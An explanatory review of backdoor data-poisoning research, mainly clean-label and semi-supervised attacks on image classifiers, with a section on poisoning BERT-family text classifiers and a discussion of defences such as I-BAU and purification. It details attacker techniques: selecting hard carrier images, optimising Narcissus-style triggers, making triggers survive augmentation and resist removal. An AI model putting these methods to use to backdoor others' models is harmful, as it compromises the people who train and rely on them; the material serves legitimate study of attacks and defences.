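# What makes data poisoning triggers work in semi-supervised and clean-label learning

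## Poisoned training data, triggers and unlabelled images

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary images but assigns images that carry the trigger to a target class chosen by the attacker. This learned response is the backdoor, and altering training data to produce it is a form of data poisoning. The best-known example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which a street-sign classifier mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them.

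Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model, which gives the attacker full control of training. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish this from a weaker attacker who can only add images to a collection that someone else will train on, for instance by posting them online. Work on correctly labelled and unlabelled data mostly concerns the weaker attacker, who controls only the added images, while the victim chooses the network and the training method.

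### Why a wrong label helps the attacker

An image classifier gives each class a probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the image's label. A model that gives the label 0.99 pays about 0.01, and one that gives it 0.01 pays about 4.6. Poisoned examples simply join the sum, as Guo and colleagues write it:

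$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})\Big)$$

Here f is the network, θ its parameters, x an image and y its label, and the tilde marks the poisoned versions. The network is trained in the usual way. A backdoor forms only if relying on the trigger is a good way to reduce this sum.

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. For example, Gu and colleagues add a small pixel pattern to the corner of a handwritten 7 and label it "1". Its strokes resemble those of the clean 7s in the training set, so the network can learn the label "1" only from the pattern, unless it memorises each altered image separately. Guo and colleagues report that, with a poisoning rate of 10%, the trigger worked on more than 99% of test digits, while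 accuracy on unaltered digits fell by 0.17%.

The attack can work with much less poisoned data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated it on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs, and found it very effective with about 75 mislabelled images.

The wrong labels also make the attack detectable. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to compute the loss on each image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the 300 or so with the highest loss, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone who looked at those 20 would see that the labels were wrong, such as a truck labelled "bird".

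### Why a correct label stands in the way

Clean-label poisoning avoids this kind of exposure because every altered example keeps its correct label. The carrier images, the originals to which the attacker adds the trigger, therefore come from the target class itself. If that class is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of birds. The network can predict the label without the trigger, because it learns from thousands of clean images to recognise birds by features such as the beak and feathers. Once the model gives the correct label of a poisoned bird a probability of 0.99, using the trigger can reduce the loss by only 0.01, and gradient descent gives most weight to examples on which the model still does badly.

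Turner and colleagues tested how much the standard attack depends on wrong labels by restricting it to correctly labelled images. With wrong labels, 75 images had been enough, but with correct labels the attack worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes, even when they put the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class.

The explanation has held up in later work, including work on text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) says that the content of a clean-label example already fits its label, so the model is less likely to associate the trigger with that label. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) adds that randomly chosen target-class images resemble the clean images around them, which is why an attacker needs so many. Natural features are also hard to suppress. *Towards Sample-specific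 Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) reports that a model still performed well after those features were distorted across its entire training set, with pixels changed by up to 16 steps out of 255.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that the trigger must compete with the features that naturally belong to the target class. This is a metaphor, since both reduce the same loss and a network can use both at once. But it suggests that an attacker might either make the natural features less useful, which leaves more loss for the trigger to reduce, or make the trigger easier to learn. Triggers can still succeed despite this competition. Yang and colleagues reached a success rate of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled images and a faint fixed pattern.

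### Learning from images without labels

Labelling images is expensive, so semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Most of the poisoning experiments use FixMatch, an algorithm that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues introduced in 2020. It reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40.

FixMatch adds two losses together. The supervised loss is cross-entropy on the labelled images after weak augmentation, which flips each image horizontally half the time and randomly shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction.

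For an unlabelled image, the model first looks at a weakly augmented copy, the weak view, and produces a probability for each class. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, FixMatch takes that class as the image's pseudo-label, a stand-in for the label that nobody supplied. If no class reaches the threshold, the image has no effect on that training step. The model then sees a second copy under strong augmentation, with heavy recolouring or distortion and a region blanked out. The consistency loss is the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the model's prediction for this strong view:

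$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

In this formula, u is an unlabelled image, q the prediction for its weak view, q̂ the resulting pseudo-label, τ the threshold, 𝒜 the strong augmentation, p_m the model's predicted probabilities and H the cross-entropy. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. B is the number of labelled images in a training step and μB the number of unlabelled ones. Training minimises the supervised loss plus λ times this loss. Sohn and colleagues set B to 64, μB to 448 and λ to 1.

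Suppose the threshold is 0.95, FixMatch's usual setting. The model scores the weak view of one photograph 0.97 for "horse", so "horse" becomes its pseudo-label. The model scores the strong view only 0.60 for "horse", so the loss for that image is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. Another photograph's top score on its weak view is 0.90, which is below the threshold, so FixMatch leaves it out of the loss for now. It may be included later, since more predictions reach the threshold as the model improves.

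Sohn and colleagues found the lowest error with a confidence threshold of 0.95, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. When they computed the loss on weak views instead of strong ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance. A trainer therefore cannot simply drop strong augmentation, so an attacker has to allow for the trigger being recoloured or partly covered.

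Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, argue that this style of training is vulnerable to poisoning. The labelled set is small enough to check by hand, but the unlabelled set is meant to be used without checking. This makes it easy for an attacker to add images, but the attacker has less control over what the model learns from them. In supervised poisoning, as Connor and Emanuele (2022) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, the label stays fixed however confusing the image becomes. In semi-supervised training, the model labels the unlabelled images itself, may change those labels as training goes on, and learns nothing from an image it is unsure about. A truck with a trigger will most likely get the pseudo-label "truck", which doesn't help an attacker who wants the model to associate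 the trigger with "horse".

An image of a horse with a trigger is more likely to work for the attacker. The model has learned to recognise horses from clean labelled images, so it gives the image the pseudo-label the attacker wants, and the image then acts much like a clean-label poisoned example. Strong augmentation makes the horse harder to recognise, so the trigger can again help reduce the loss. In the worked example above, the distorted horse still had a loss of 0.51. The network can reduce that loss by getting better at recognising distorted horses or, if enough of the trigger survives the augmentation, by relying on the trigger.

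All of this depends on correct pseudo-labels, which the attacker cannot guarantee. When Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with one labelled image per class, median accuracy was 78% if those images were highly typical of their classes, and 10%, no better than chance, if they were outliers. Other semi-supervised algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the loss on unlabelled images, while self-supervised learning trains a feature extractor before using any labels.

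### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. With T for the act of adding the trigger, Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, so the measure covers 9,000 images, and a success rate of 80% means the model assigns 7,200 triggered images to the target class. A model guessing at random would score 10%.

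Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test images without the trigger. An attacker wants it to match that of an unpoisoned model, because a drop would raise suspicion. But this average can hide failure in a single class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in one class, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class without it, but that class was only a tenth of the test set. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore report accuracy on clean target-class images separately.

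Trigger strength is the largest change that the trigger makes to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. It is a rough guide to visibility and ignores how much of the image the trigger covers. The black-and-white corner patch that Turner and colleagues adopted from Gu and colleagues can change a pixel by the full 255, but it covers only nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The pattern that Yang and colleagues used has a strength of 10 and covers the whole image.

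### The image sets, and what a poisoning rate hides

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 holds 32×32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives its size as 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images for each.
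- SVHN consists of digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View, according to its description on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets; Shejwalkar and colleagues used 73,257 for training, unevenly spread over ten classes.
- STL-10 has larger photographs, 96×96 pixels, with 5,000 labelled images in ten classes and 100,000 unlabelled ones, which Stanford University describes as coming from "a similar but different distribution".

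Papers usually give the amount of poison as a percentage, either of the whole training set or of the target class. Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images, all from the target class. That is 0.2% of the 50,000 training images, but 2% of the 5,000 in the target class. Guo and colleagues define both rates, which convert as follows for CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Share of the target class | Used by |
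|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | Turner and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% | Turner and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| 300 | 0.6% | 6% | Turner and colleagues |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | Connor and Emanuele |
| 1,250 | 2.5% | 25% | Turner and colleagues |
| 5,000 | 10% | 100% | Turner and colleagues |

Mixing percentages of the whole training set with percentages of one class can distort a comparison badly. Turner and colleagues give 0.15% of the whole training set for their dirty-label attack and 25% of one class for the clean-label version that mostly failed. The clean-label version used about 17 times as many poisoned images (1,250 against 75), although the percentages differ by a factor of more than 160.

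The same poisoning rate can represent very different shares of the target class in different datasets. Shejwalkar and colleagues also poisoned 100 images in CIFAR-100, again 0.2% of the training set, but there 100 images are equal in number to a fifth of the target class. For a clean-label attacker, who alters only images in the target class, 0.2% is therefore ten times as large a share of that class on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Even by altering every image in the class, such an attacker could poison at most 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set.

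## Label-consistent poisoning and images that are hard to recognise

Turner and colleagues concluded from their failed baseline that a network learns the trigger from a correctly labelled image only if the image is hard to classify without it. If the model gives "bird" a probability of only 0.10 for a picture of a bird, the loss is 2.3, and the trigger can remove nearly all of it. They therefore made the carrier images harder to classify before adding the trigger, while keeping the changes small enough for a person to accept the label. They call such an attack label-consistent.

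### Two ways to weaken the natural features

The more successful remedy was an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change that leads a model to misclassify an image. Attackers usually add such changes to the images they show a finished model. Turner and colleagues added them to training images instead. For an image x with label y, they searched for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

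Here L is the loss of a separate model with parameters θ, which the attacker has trained in advance, and ε limits the size of the change. The victim's model does not exist yet, but perturbations that fool one model often fool others. The researchers measured size as Euclidean distance (p = 2) and set ε to 300. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, this would change each value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

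The other remedy used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a short list of numbers, a latent vector, into a realistic image. Similar vectors give similar images, so a path between two vectors produces a gradual transition from one picture to another. To spoil a picture of a frog, for example, they found the vectors z₁ and z₂ whose images came closest to that frog and to some horse, and generated an image from a point in between:

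$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\big)$$

At τ = 0 the generator G approximately reproduces the frog, and at τ = 1 the horse. (The paper prints the two weights the other way round, but its images fit this order.) The researchers stopped at τ = 0.2. Within these limits on ε and τ, every image they inspected still matched its label.

They began with the fully visible corner patch and no data augmentation, and attacked each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. With 75 perturbed images, 1.5% of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Images that carried the patch but were otherwise unaltered had been ineffective with fewer than 300. The GAN images also worked better than unaltered ones, though by a smaller margin. With both methods, larger changes to the images made the attack stronger. Clean accuracy stayed at 87%, except when they poisoned the entire class.

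These attackers knew the victim's architecture and had the same training data. Turner and colleagues also computed perturbations on a different type of network, trained on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same classes but different photographs. The attack was weaker but still did much better than the baseline. Even blending a carrier's pixels with those of another picture, without a generative model, gave some improvement.

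### Evidence that the network relies on the trigger

Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss of 300 perturbed "automobile" images during training, because a higher success rate alone does not prove the explanation. With the trigger, the images' loss was similar to that of clean images, and often lower. When the researchers removed the trigger, the loss was high throughout training. The network was therefore predicting "automobile" from the trigger and had not learned to recognise these particular cars. The other nine classes showed the same pattern.

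Perturbation and the GAN both make images harder to classify, so difficulty alone does not explain why perturbation worked better. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN images are blurry and have few clear features. Little else in these images affects the prediction, so a network can classify them by associating the trigger only weakly with the target class. That association is too weak to change the prediction when the trigger appears on a sharp picture of a truck or a cat at test time. A perturbed image contains features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn an association strong enough to override them.

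They tested this idea by adding random noise to "dog" images before applying the trigger. A little noise generally strengthened the attack and a lot weakened it, as the explanation predicts. A useful carrier image must therefore be hard to classify but still contain clear features. However, the experiment covers only one class and is indirect evidence about the GAN images.

### The four-corner trigger

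Most image classifiers train with augmentation, which can damage a small trigger. Turner and colleagues used random left-right flips and crops of 2 pixels. A flip moves a patch to the opposite side of the image, and a crop can cut off two of the three rows or columns in a 3×3 patch. At test time, however, the patch always appears intact in its original corner. In their experiments on the "frog" class, augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially useless.

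They solved this by putting a copy of the patch in every corner, each a mirror image of its neighbours. A left-right flip swaps the left and right copies, leaving the whole trigger unchanged. A crop that shifts the picture down and to the right cuts into the copies along the bottom and right edges, but the top-left copy moves inwards intact, and at least one copy likewise survives a shift in any other direction. The same reasoning applies to the larger shifts in FixMatch's weak augmentation, up to 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, but not to the recolouring and blanking in its strong augmentation.

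Data augmentation raised the success rate of the four-corner trigger. Turner and colleagues conjecture that flipped and cropped images are harder to learn, which encourages the network to use the trigger, the one pattern that stays the same. This fits their explanation that triggers work better on images that are hard to recognise, but they did not test the conjecture separately.

A fainter trigger required more poisoned images. With perturbed "dog" images and the trigger strength reduced from 255 to 16, poisoning 75 images no longer worked, but poisoning 300 did. The trigger only needs to be faint in the training set, where someone might inspect the images. When the network was trained with a strength of 16 and tested with the full-strength patch, every attack that had exceeded a 20% success rate with the faint trigger rose to nearly 100%. A success rate measured with the faint trigger can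 therefore greatly understate how well the network has learned to respond to the trigger.

In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) found that hard carriers worked less well on larger photographs. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection with about 1,000 training images per class, and poisoned 5% of the training set, about half the target class. Their perturbations fooled a classifier on 95.69% of images, but the attack succeeded only 15.03% of the time. Random noise spread over the whole image, with no perturbation of the carrier, succeeded 41.29% of the time.

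The comparison shows that using a hard-to-recognise image cannot make up for an ineffective trigger, but it is not a close replication. Luo and colleagues placed a square in one corner instead of all four. They also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for only one pass through the data, so it had little time to learn the square.

### Choosing images that are already unusual

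An attacker can also choose images that are already hard to recognise, instead of altering images to make them so. Every class includes some images that differ from the rest, such as a bird seen from an odd angle. Earlier work on dirty-label poisoning found that some poisoned images matter more than others. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) counted forgetting events for each poisoned image, which are the times during training when the model's prediction went from correct to incorrect. Removing up to 40% of the poisoned images, starting with those the model forgot least often, hardly reduced the attack's success rate.

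*Wicked Oddities* tests whether choosing which images to poison also helps when every label is correct and the attacker has images from the target class only. The attacker, for example, could be a supplier who provides the photographs of one plant species for a larger collection. The study first trained a model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and ranked images by the error in its predicted probabilities. Poisoning harder images, those with larger errors, gave higher success rates, but this ranking requires images from the other nine classes, which the attacker does not have.

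The study therefore used a feature extractor that other researchers had already trained on a different set of images. The extractor g converts each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The score of an image x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the target class:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{g(x)^{\top} g(x_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(x_i)\|}\right)$$

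The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A typical bird therefore has a score near 0, and an unusual one has a higher score. The attacker puts the trigger on the images with the highest scores, without training a model or seeing another class. The score only roughly matches the ranking based on all ten classes (their correlation is 0.50), but the table shows that it still helped. The study used k = 50 and a ResNet-18, a common image network, as the victim's model. The attacker poisoned 10% of the target class, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 150 in GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes.

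| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random carriers | CIFAR-10, unusual carriers | Traffic signs, random carriers | Traffic signs, unusual carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 45.0% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 37.6% | 52.9% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| Wave-like stripes | 60.5% | 80.6% | 48.1% | 57.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of which images to poison alone doubled the patch's success rate. It made a smaller difference for the overlaid picture, which covers the whole image. The attacker also doesn't need access to the whole target class. In another experiment with the stripes, the attacker could see only 1,000 of the 5,000 target-class images and poisoned 250 of them. *Wicked Oddities* reports a success rate of 68.92% when the poisoned images were unusual ones and 45.27% when they were chosen at random. The gains also extended to transformers, where the patch's success rate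 rose from 11.26% to 47.20% with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

The results on traffic signs were weaker. Selection by nearest neighbours still helped, but the patch remained almost useless. These images look very different from the photographs the extractor was trained on, and the classes vary widely in size. A second way to find hard images, also tested in the study, is to train a classifier to separate the target class from 200 unrelated classes and then pick the images with the highest loss. On traffic signs, this classifier did worse than random choice in several cases, although the paper describes the improvements there as consistent. With the overlaid picture and a VGG19 network, for example, success was 26.36% with random choice and 20.23% with the classifier.

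A comparison of easy, random and hard images under the same trigger gives the clearest evidence that the choice of images to poison matters. The trigger came from Narcissus, which computes a trigger to resemble the target class. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the average success rate over three runs was 13.06% for easy images, 56.16% for random ones and 89.65% for hard ones. Even a trigger designed for the target class can therefore fail if the images already fit their label too well. The study did not test whether choosing hard images and then perturbing them would work better than either step alone.

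### Which images count as hard

The choice of difficulty measure affects the attack's success rate. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared several measures using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With a small patch trigger, randomly chosen images gave a success rate of 37%, the images with the highest loss gave 53%, and those with the most forgetting events gave 72%. A combined measure reached 82% by also favouring images that the model confused with a wider range of wrong classes.

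Wu and colleagues conclude that this range matters more for larger triggers. They overlaid a picture on part or all of the image and compared the combined measure with forgetting events alone. The best combination added about 14 points when the trigger filled the 32×32 image but only about 4 points at each of three smaller sizes, so the trend rests mainly on the full-size trigger. Small differences between measures may also mean little, because the patch's success rate with randomly chosen images was 37% in one comparison and 20% in another at the same poisoning rate. The advantage over random choice is much larger. On CIFAR-100, poisoning the 100 most-forgotten images, a fifth of the target class, instead of 100 random ones raised the patch's success rate from 7% to 59%. Selection helped less when they poisoned half the class, raising the rate from 51% to 80%.

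Unusual images are not the best ones to poison in every kind of attack. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with only 20 poisoned images. They divided the images outside the target class into 20 groups by content and poisoned the most typical image in each. With a patch trigger, this gave a success rate of 98.32%, compared with 81.22% for randomly chosen images. A selection method that can favour images from sparse regions of the data reached only about 51%.

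This is consistent with the clean-label results. Nothing in a picture of a truck supports the label "bird", so a wrong label makes even a typical truck a hard example. Choosing an unusual truck adds little, and the 20 carriers may be more useful if they represent the range of images on which the trigger must later work. In the same comparison, selecting carriers by forgetting events still helped, but raised success only to 86.07%. Unusual carriers therefore seem to help mainly by offsetting the disadvantage of a correct label.

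### A test on text

Kirci and Gursoy tested the same idea on text classifiers. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of comments labelled as hateful or clean, with a poisoning rate of 2%. The triggers were an inserted sentence, meaningless words such as "cf", a Biblical style of writing and a fixed sentence structure. To find hard examples, they trained the language model BERT on the data and recorded the probability it gave to each text's correct label. They then poisoned the target-class texts with the lowest probabilities.

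Across 48 combinations of four models, three datasets and four triggers, the average success rate was 42.2% with random texts and 67.7% with the hardest ones. The hardest texts gave the best result in 24 combinations, including ties, and random texts in 8. Kirci and Gursoy also tried texts to which BERT gave a probability just above or just below 0.5. These averaged 55.2% and 53.1%, so texts that BERT misclassified with high confidence worked better than texts with probabilities near 0.5.

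The average overstates the benefit, because six of the random runs appear to have failed for another reason. Each has a success rate of zero and a clean accuracy of either 86.0% or 49.9%, which suggests that the model gave every text the same label. Leaving out those six combinations raises the random average to 48.2% and keeps the average for the hardest texts at 67.7%, so the gain falls from 25.5 points to 19.5, which is still substantial.

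The benefit of choosing hard texts also depends heavily on the model. Against the LSTM, an older and simpler type of network, the average success rate rose only from about 58% to 61%. The model used to choose the texts matters too. With the inserted-sentence trigger on film reviews, the attack on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, succeeded 90.3% of the time when BERT chose the reviews, but only 5.0% when an LSTM chose them, about the same as with random reviews. A text that is hard for one kind of model may not be hard for another, so the attacker needs to choose texts with a model reasonably similar to the target.

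Label errors in the original dataset may also explain part of the gain. Some texts that BERT confidently misclassifies may be mislabelled, and poisoning them would resemble a dirty-label attack even though the attacker changed no labels. Kirci and Gursoy do not separate these texts from correctly labelled but difficult ones.

Researchers have also applied the idea to malware detection. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) includes a strategy that adds the trigger to harmless programs resembling malware, following an earlier argument that such programs are more effective carriers.

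All of these experiments use supervised training, where an image carrying the trigger keeps its label however hard it is to recognise. In FixMatch, the model's confidence on a hard-to-recognise image may instead fall below the threshold, or the image may receive the pseudo-label of another class.

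## Triggers that carry features of the target class

An attacker can choose a trigger that is easier to learn instead of making the carrier images harder to recognise. The corner patch in Turner and colleagues' attack is unrelated to birds or trucks, so a network can learn to connect it with the target class only from the poisoned images. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is why arbitrary triggers need so many poisoned images. The paper's attack, Narcissus, computes the trigger from the target class.

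### A pattern computed from the class

Ideally, the attacker would take the victim's finished model and search for the faint pattern that most increases its confidence in the target class. That model does not exist yet, so Zeng and colleagues use a substitute. They train a network on public images of a related kind, such as other people's faces if the victim is building a face recogniser, and then adapt it to examples of the target class. With this substitute they solve

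$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sub}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

Here D_t is the attacker's set of target-class images, t the target class, f_sub the substitute model, L the loss and ε the trigger strength. The pattern δ is the same for every image. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the substitute model gives it a probability of 0.80 for one image, a loss of 0.22. A pattern that raises the probability to 0.95 cuts the loss to 0.05, and the attacker searches for the pattern that most reduces the total loss over all the bird images. By contrast, Turner and colleagues used perturbations that differed from image to image and increased the loss.

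The attacker needs examples of the target class, some related images and a general idea of the victim's task, but does not need to know about the other classes or the victim's network. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, needed a model trained on every class.

Zeng and colleagues attacked one class in each of three datasets. They used a trigger strength of 16 in training and tripled it to 48 at test time, which they found raised the success rate. The last column gives the best result among three other clean-label attacks that used the same number of poisoned images.

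| Training set | Classes | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Narcissus | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.36% | 3.21% |
| PubFig (faces) | 83 | 3 | 0.024% | 99.89% | 1.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 50 | 0.05% | 85.81% | 1.72% |

The 25 CIFAR-10 images make up 0.5% of the target class, while the 50 Tiny-ImageNet images make up 10%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.20% with poisoning and 95.59% without it. The pattern succeeded only 0.44% of the time on an unpoisoned model, so it does not simply act as an adversarial perturbation that fools any model. Even with a pattern strength of 2 in training, the attack succeeded about 31% of the time.

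The attack worked even when the substitute network's architecture differed from the victim's. Across nine pairings of three architectures, success rates ranged from 82.05% to 100%, and matching architectures did not always give the best result. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the trigger points towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends mainly on the class's own images and little on its boundaries with other classes.

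The Narcissus pattern makes carrier images easier to classify, which seems to conflict with the evidence that they should be hard to classify. But a network may readily learn a pattern distilled from features that the whole class shares, even when other features are available. The two approaches also work together. In *Wicked Oddities*, Narcissus did far better on hard carriers than on easy ones. Zeng and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

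The CIFAR-10 result is also narrow, because "bird" was the only target class. *Wicked Oddities* had much less success with the same number of randomly chosen images. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked all ten classes in turn, with a strength of 8 and 500 poisoned images for each class. The average success rate was 43.95%, with a standard deviation of 33.6 points, and the best class reached 93.59%. On a different network, built for very fast training, the average was 76.39%. Narcissus also fails in semi-supervised training.

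*FFCBA* (2025) extends the approach to attacks that can target any class. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to generate triggers that obscure an image's natural features and carry robust features of the chosen class. However, a trigger does not have to resemble the target class. Yang and colleagues conclude from their results with a fixed pattern that a strong clean-label backdoor does not necessarily need a substitute model or an optimised trigger.

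### Does removing the trigger cost accuracy?

Zeng and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor from a trained CIFAR-10 model. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains the network, lowered the attack's success rate from 97.10% to about 91% at best. They then tried I-BAU, which repeatedly computes a pattern that misleads the model and trains the model to ignore it. One round removes most earlier backdoors of this kind, but the Narcissus backdoor still had some effect after 100 rounds.

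In later rounds, I-BAU's patterns began to show recognisable features of the training images. The version of the defence that produced the clearest features also lost the most accuracy. Zeng and colleagues concluded that their trigger is as persistent as the natural features of the class, so removing it inevitably harms the model.

This is thin evidence for such a broad claim. It comes from one target class and shows only that one defence started to remove natural features before it had fully removed the trigger. In another of Zeng and colleagues' tests, a detector that looks for unusually fine detail identified every image that carried the trigger, which suggests that the trigger is quite unlike natural features. A smoother trigger lowered the detection rate to 58.96%, but they tested how well the attack worked with that trigger using 400 poisoned images instead of 25.

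Bhat and colleagues tested persistence more directly by altering the training images before training a classifier on them. One method adjusts the pixels to improve the image's score from an energy-based model, which rates how natural an image is. Another uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) instead rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned components. The table gives the averages for Narcissus on CIFAR-10, with JPEG compression for comparison.

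| Treatment of the images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% | 94.89% |
| JPEG compression | 1.78% | 92.94% |
| Energy-based model | 1.39% | 92.92% |
| Diffusion model | 1.64% | 90.99% |
| Learned components | 1.64% | 94.61% |

All four treatments brought the success rate below 2%, but they reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 3.9 points. This loss probably occurs because each treatment alters every image, removing detail from clean photographs. The result with the smallest loss needs some caution, because Branch and colleagues also describe treating the test images, which could remove the trigger there as well.

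Keeping a trigger out of a model may be easier than removing a backdoor that the model has already learned. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) applied six defences to models trained with 80% of the target class poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the two best defences reduced the success of Narcissus from 86.48% to about 9%, but they lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 3.6 points. The defence with the larger loss, which Huo and Wolter proposed, lowered accuracy just as much when it removed the label-consistent backdoor of Turner and colleagues, whose patch resembles no class. The loss therefore need not come from natural features in the trigger. On traffic signs, another defence cut attack success from 61.70% to 13.19% while clean accuracy rose slightly.

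Narcissus is unusually hard to defend against. Huo and Wolter's defence left the other five attacks on CIFAR-10 with success rates below 4%. On CINIC-10, preprocessing the images with JPEG compression still left an average success rate of 18.89%, and 92.12% for the worst class. When Bhat and colleagues doubled the trigger strength to 16 and poisoned the entire target class, their best combination of methods reduced the success rate only from 99.35% to 53.79%. With either change alone, it brought the rate below 5%. The attack's persistence thus depends heavily on the strength of the trigger and the number of images that carry it.

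### Triggers that differ from image to image

Narcissus puts the same pattern on every image, so a defence can look for that pattern. Some dirty-label attacks avoid this by varying the trigger. WaNet warps each image slightly, and ISSBA uses a neural network to add a faint pattern that depends on the image. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* tests both with correct labels on 100 ImageNet classes of 500 training images each. Neither attack succeeded more than 2.16% of the time with the trigger on 80% of the target class.

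The study attributes this partly to the pull of the natural features, which it measured by distorting them in every training image. It computed the distortions with a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because such networks rely mostly on natural features. Accuracy on clean test images fell surprisingly little:

| Largest pixel change | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.04% | 79.82% |
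| 8 | 83.94% | 75.66% |
| 16 | 76.72% | 64.82% |

The experiment probably overstates how much the networks learned from the distorted images. The accuracies without distortion exactly match those of the networks in the study's main experiments, which had already trained on the full ImageNet collection. These networks would have known the undistorted classes from the start. A network trained from scratch on distorted images would give a cleaner measurement.

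The study's other explanation is that a varying pattern is harder to learn. The study tested this by giving every carrier the same pixel changes that WaNet or ISSBA had made to one image. These fixed triggers had higher success rates than the varying ones at every poisoning rate, by more than 30 points at low rates such as 1%. The experiment seems to have used wrong labels, because a clean-label attacker could not poison more than 1% of this training set. It therefore separates the effect of variation from the effect of competition with natural features.

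A theorem in the study supports the same conclusion. It replaces the neural network with kernel regression, which predicts from an image's similarity to the training examples, and assumes that the attacker adds the trigger to the pixel values. If f is the model's confidence in the target class on triggered test images, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f^{\text{fixed}}(\hat{x})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[f^{\text{varying}}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

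Intuitively, a fixed pattern makes every triggered test image resemble every poisoned training image in the same way, while varying patterns have less in common. The theorem assumes that images are drawn from a uniform distribution, so it is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a prediction for photographs.

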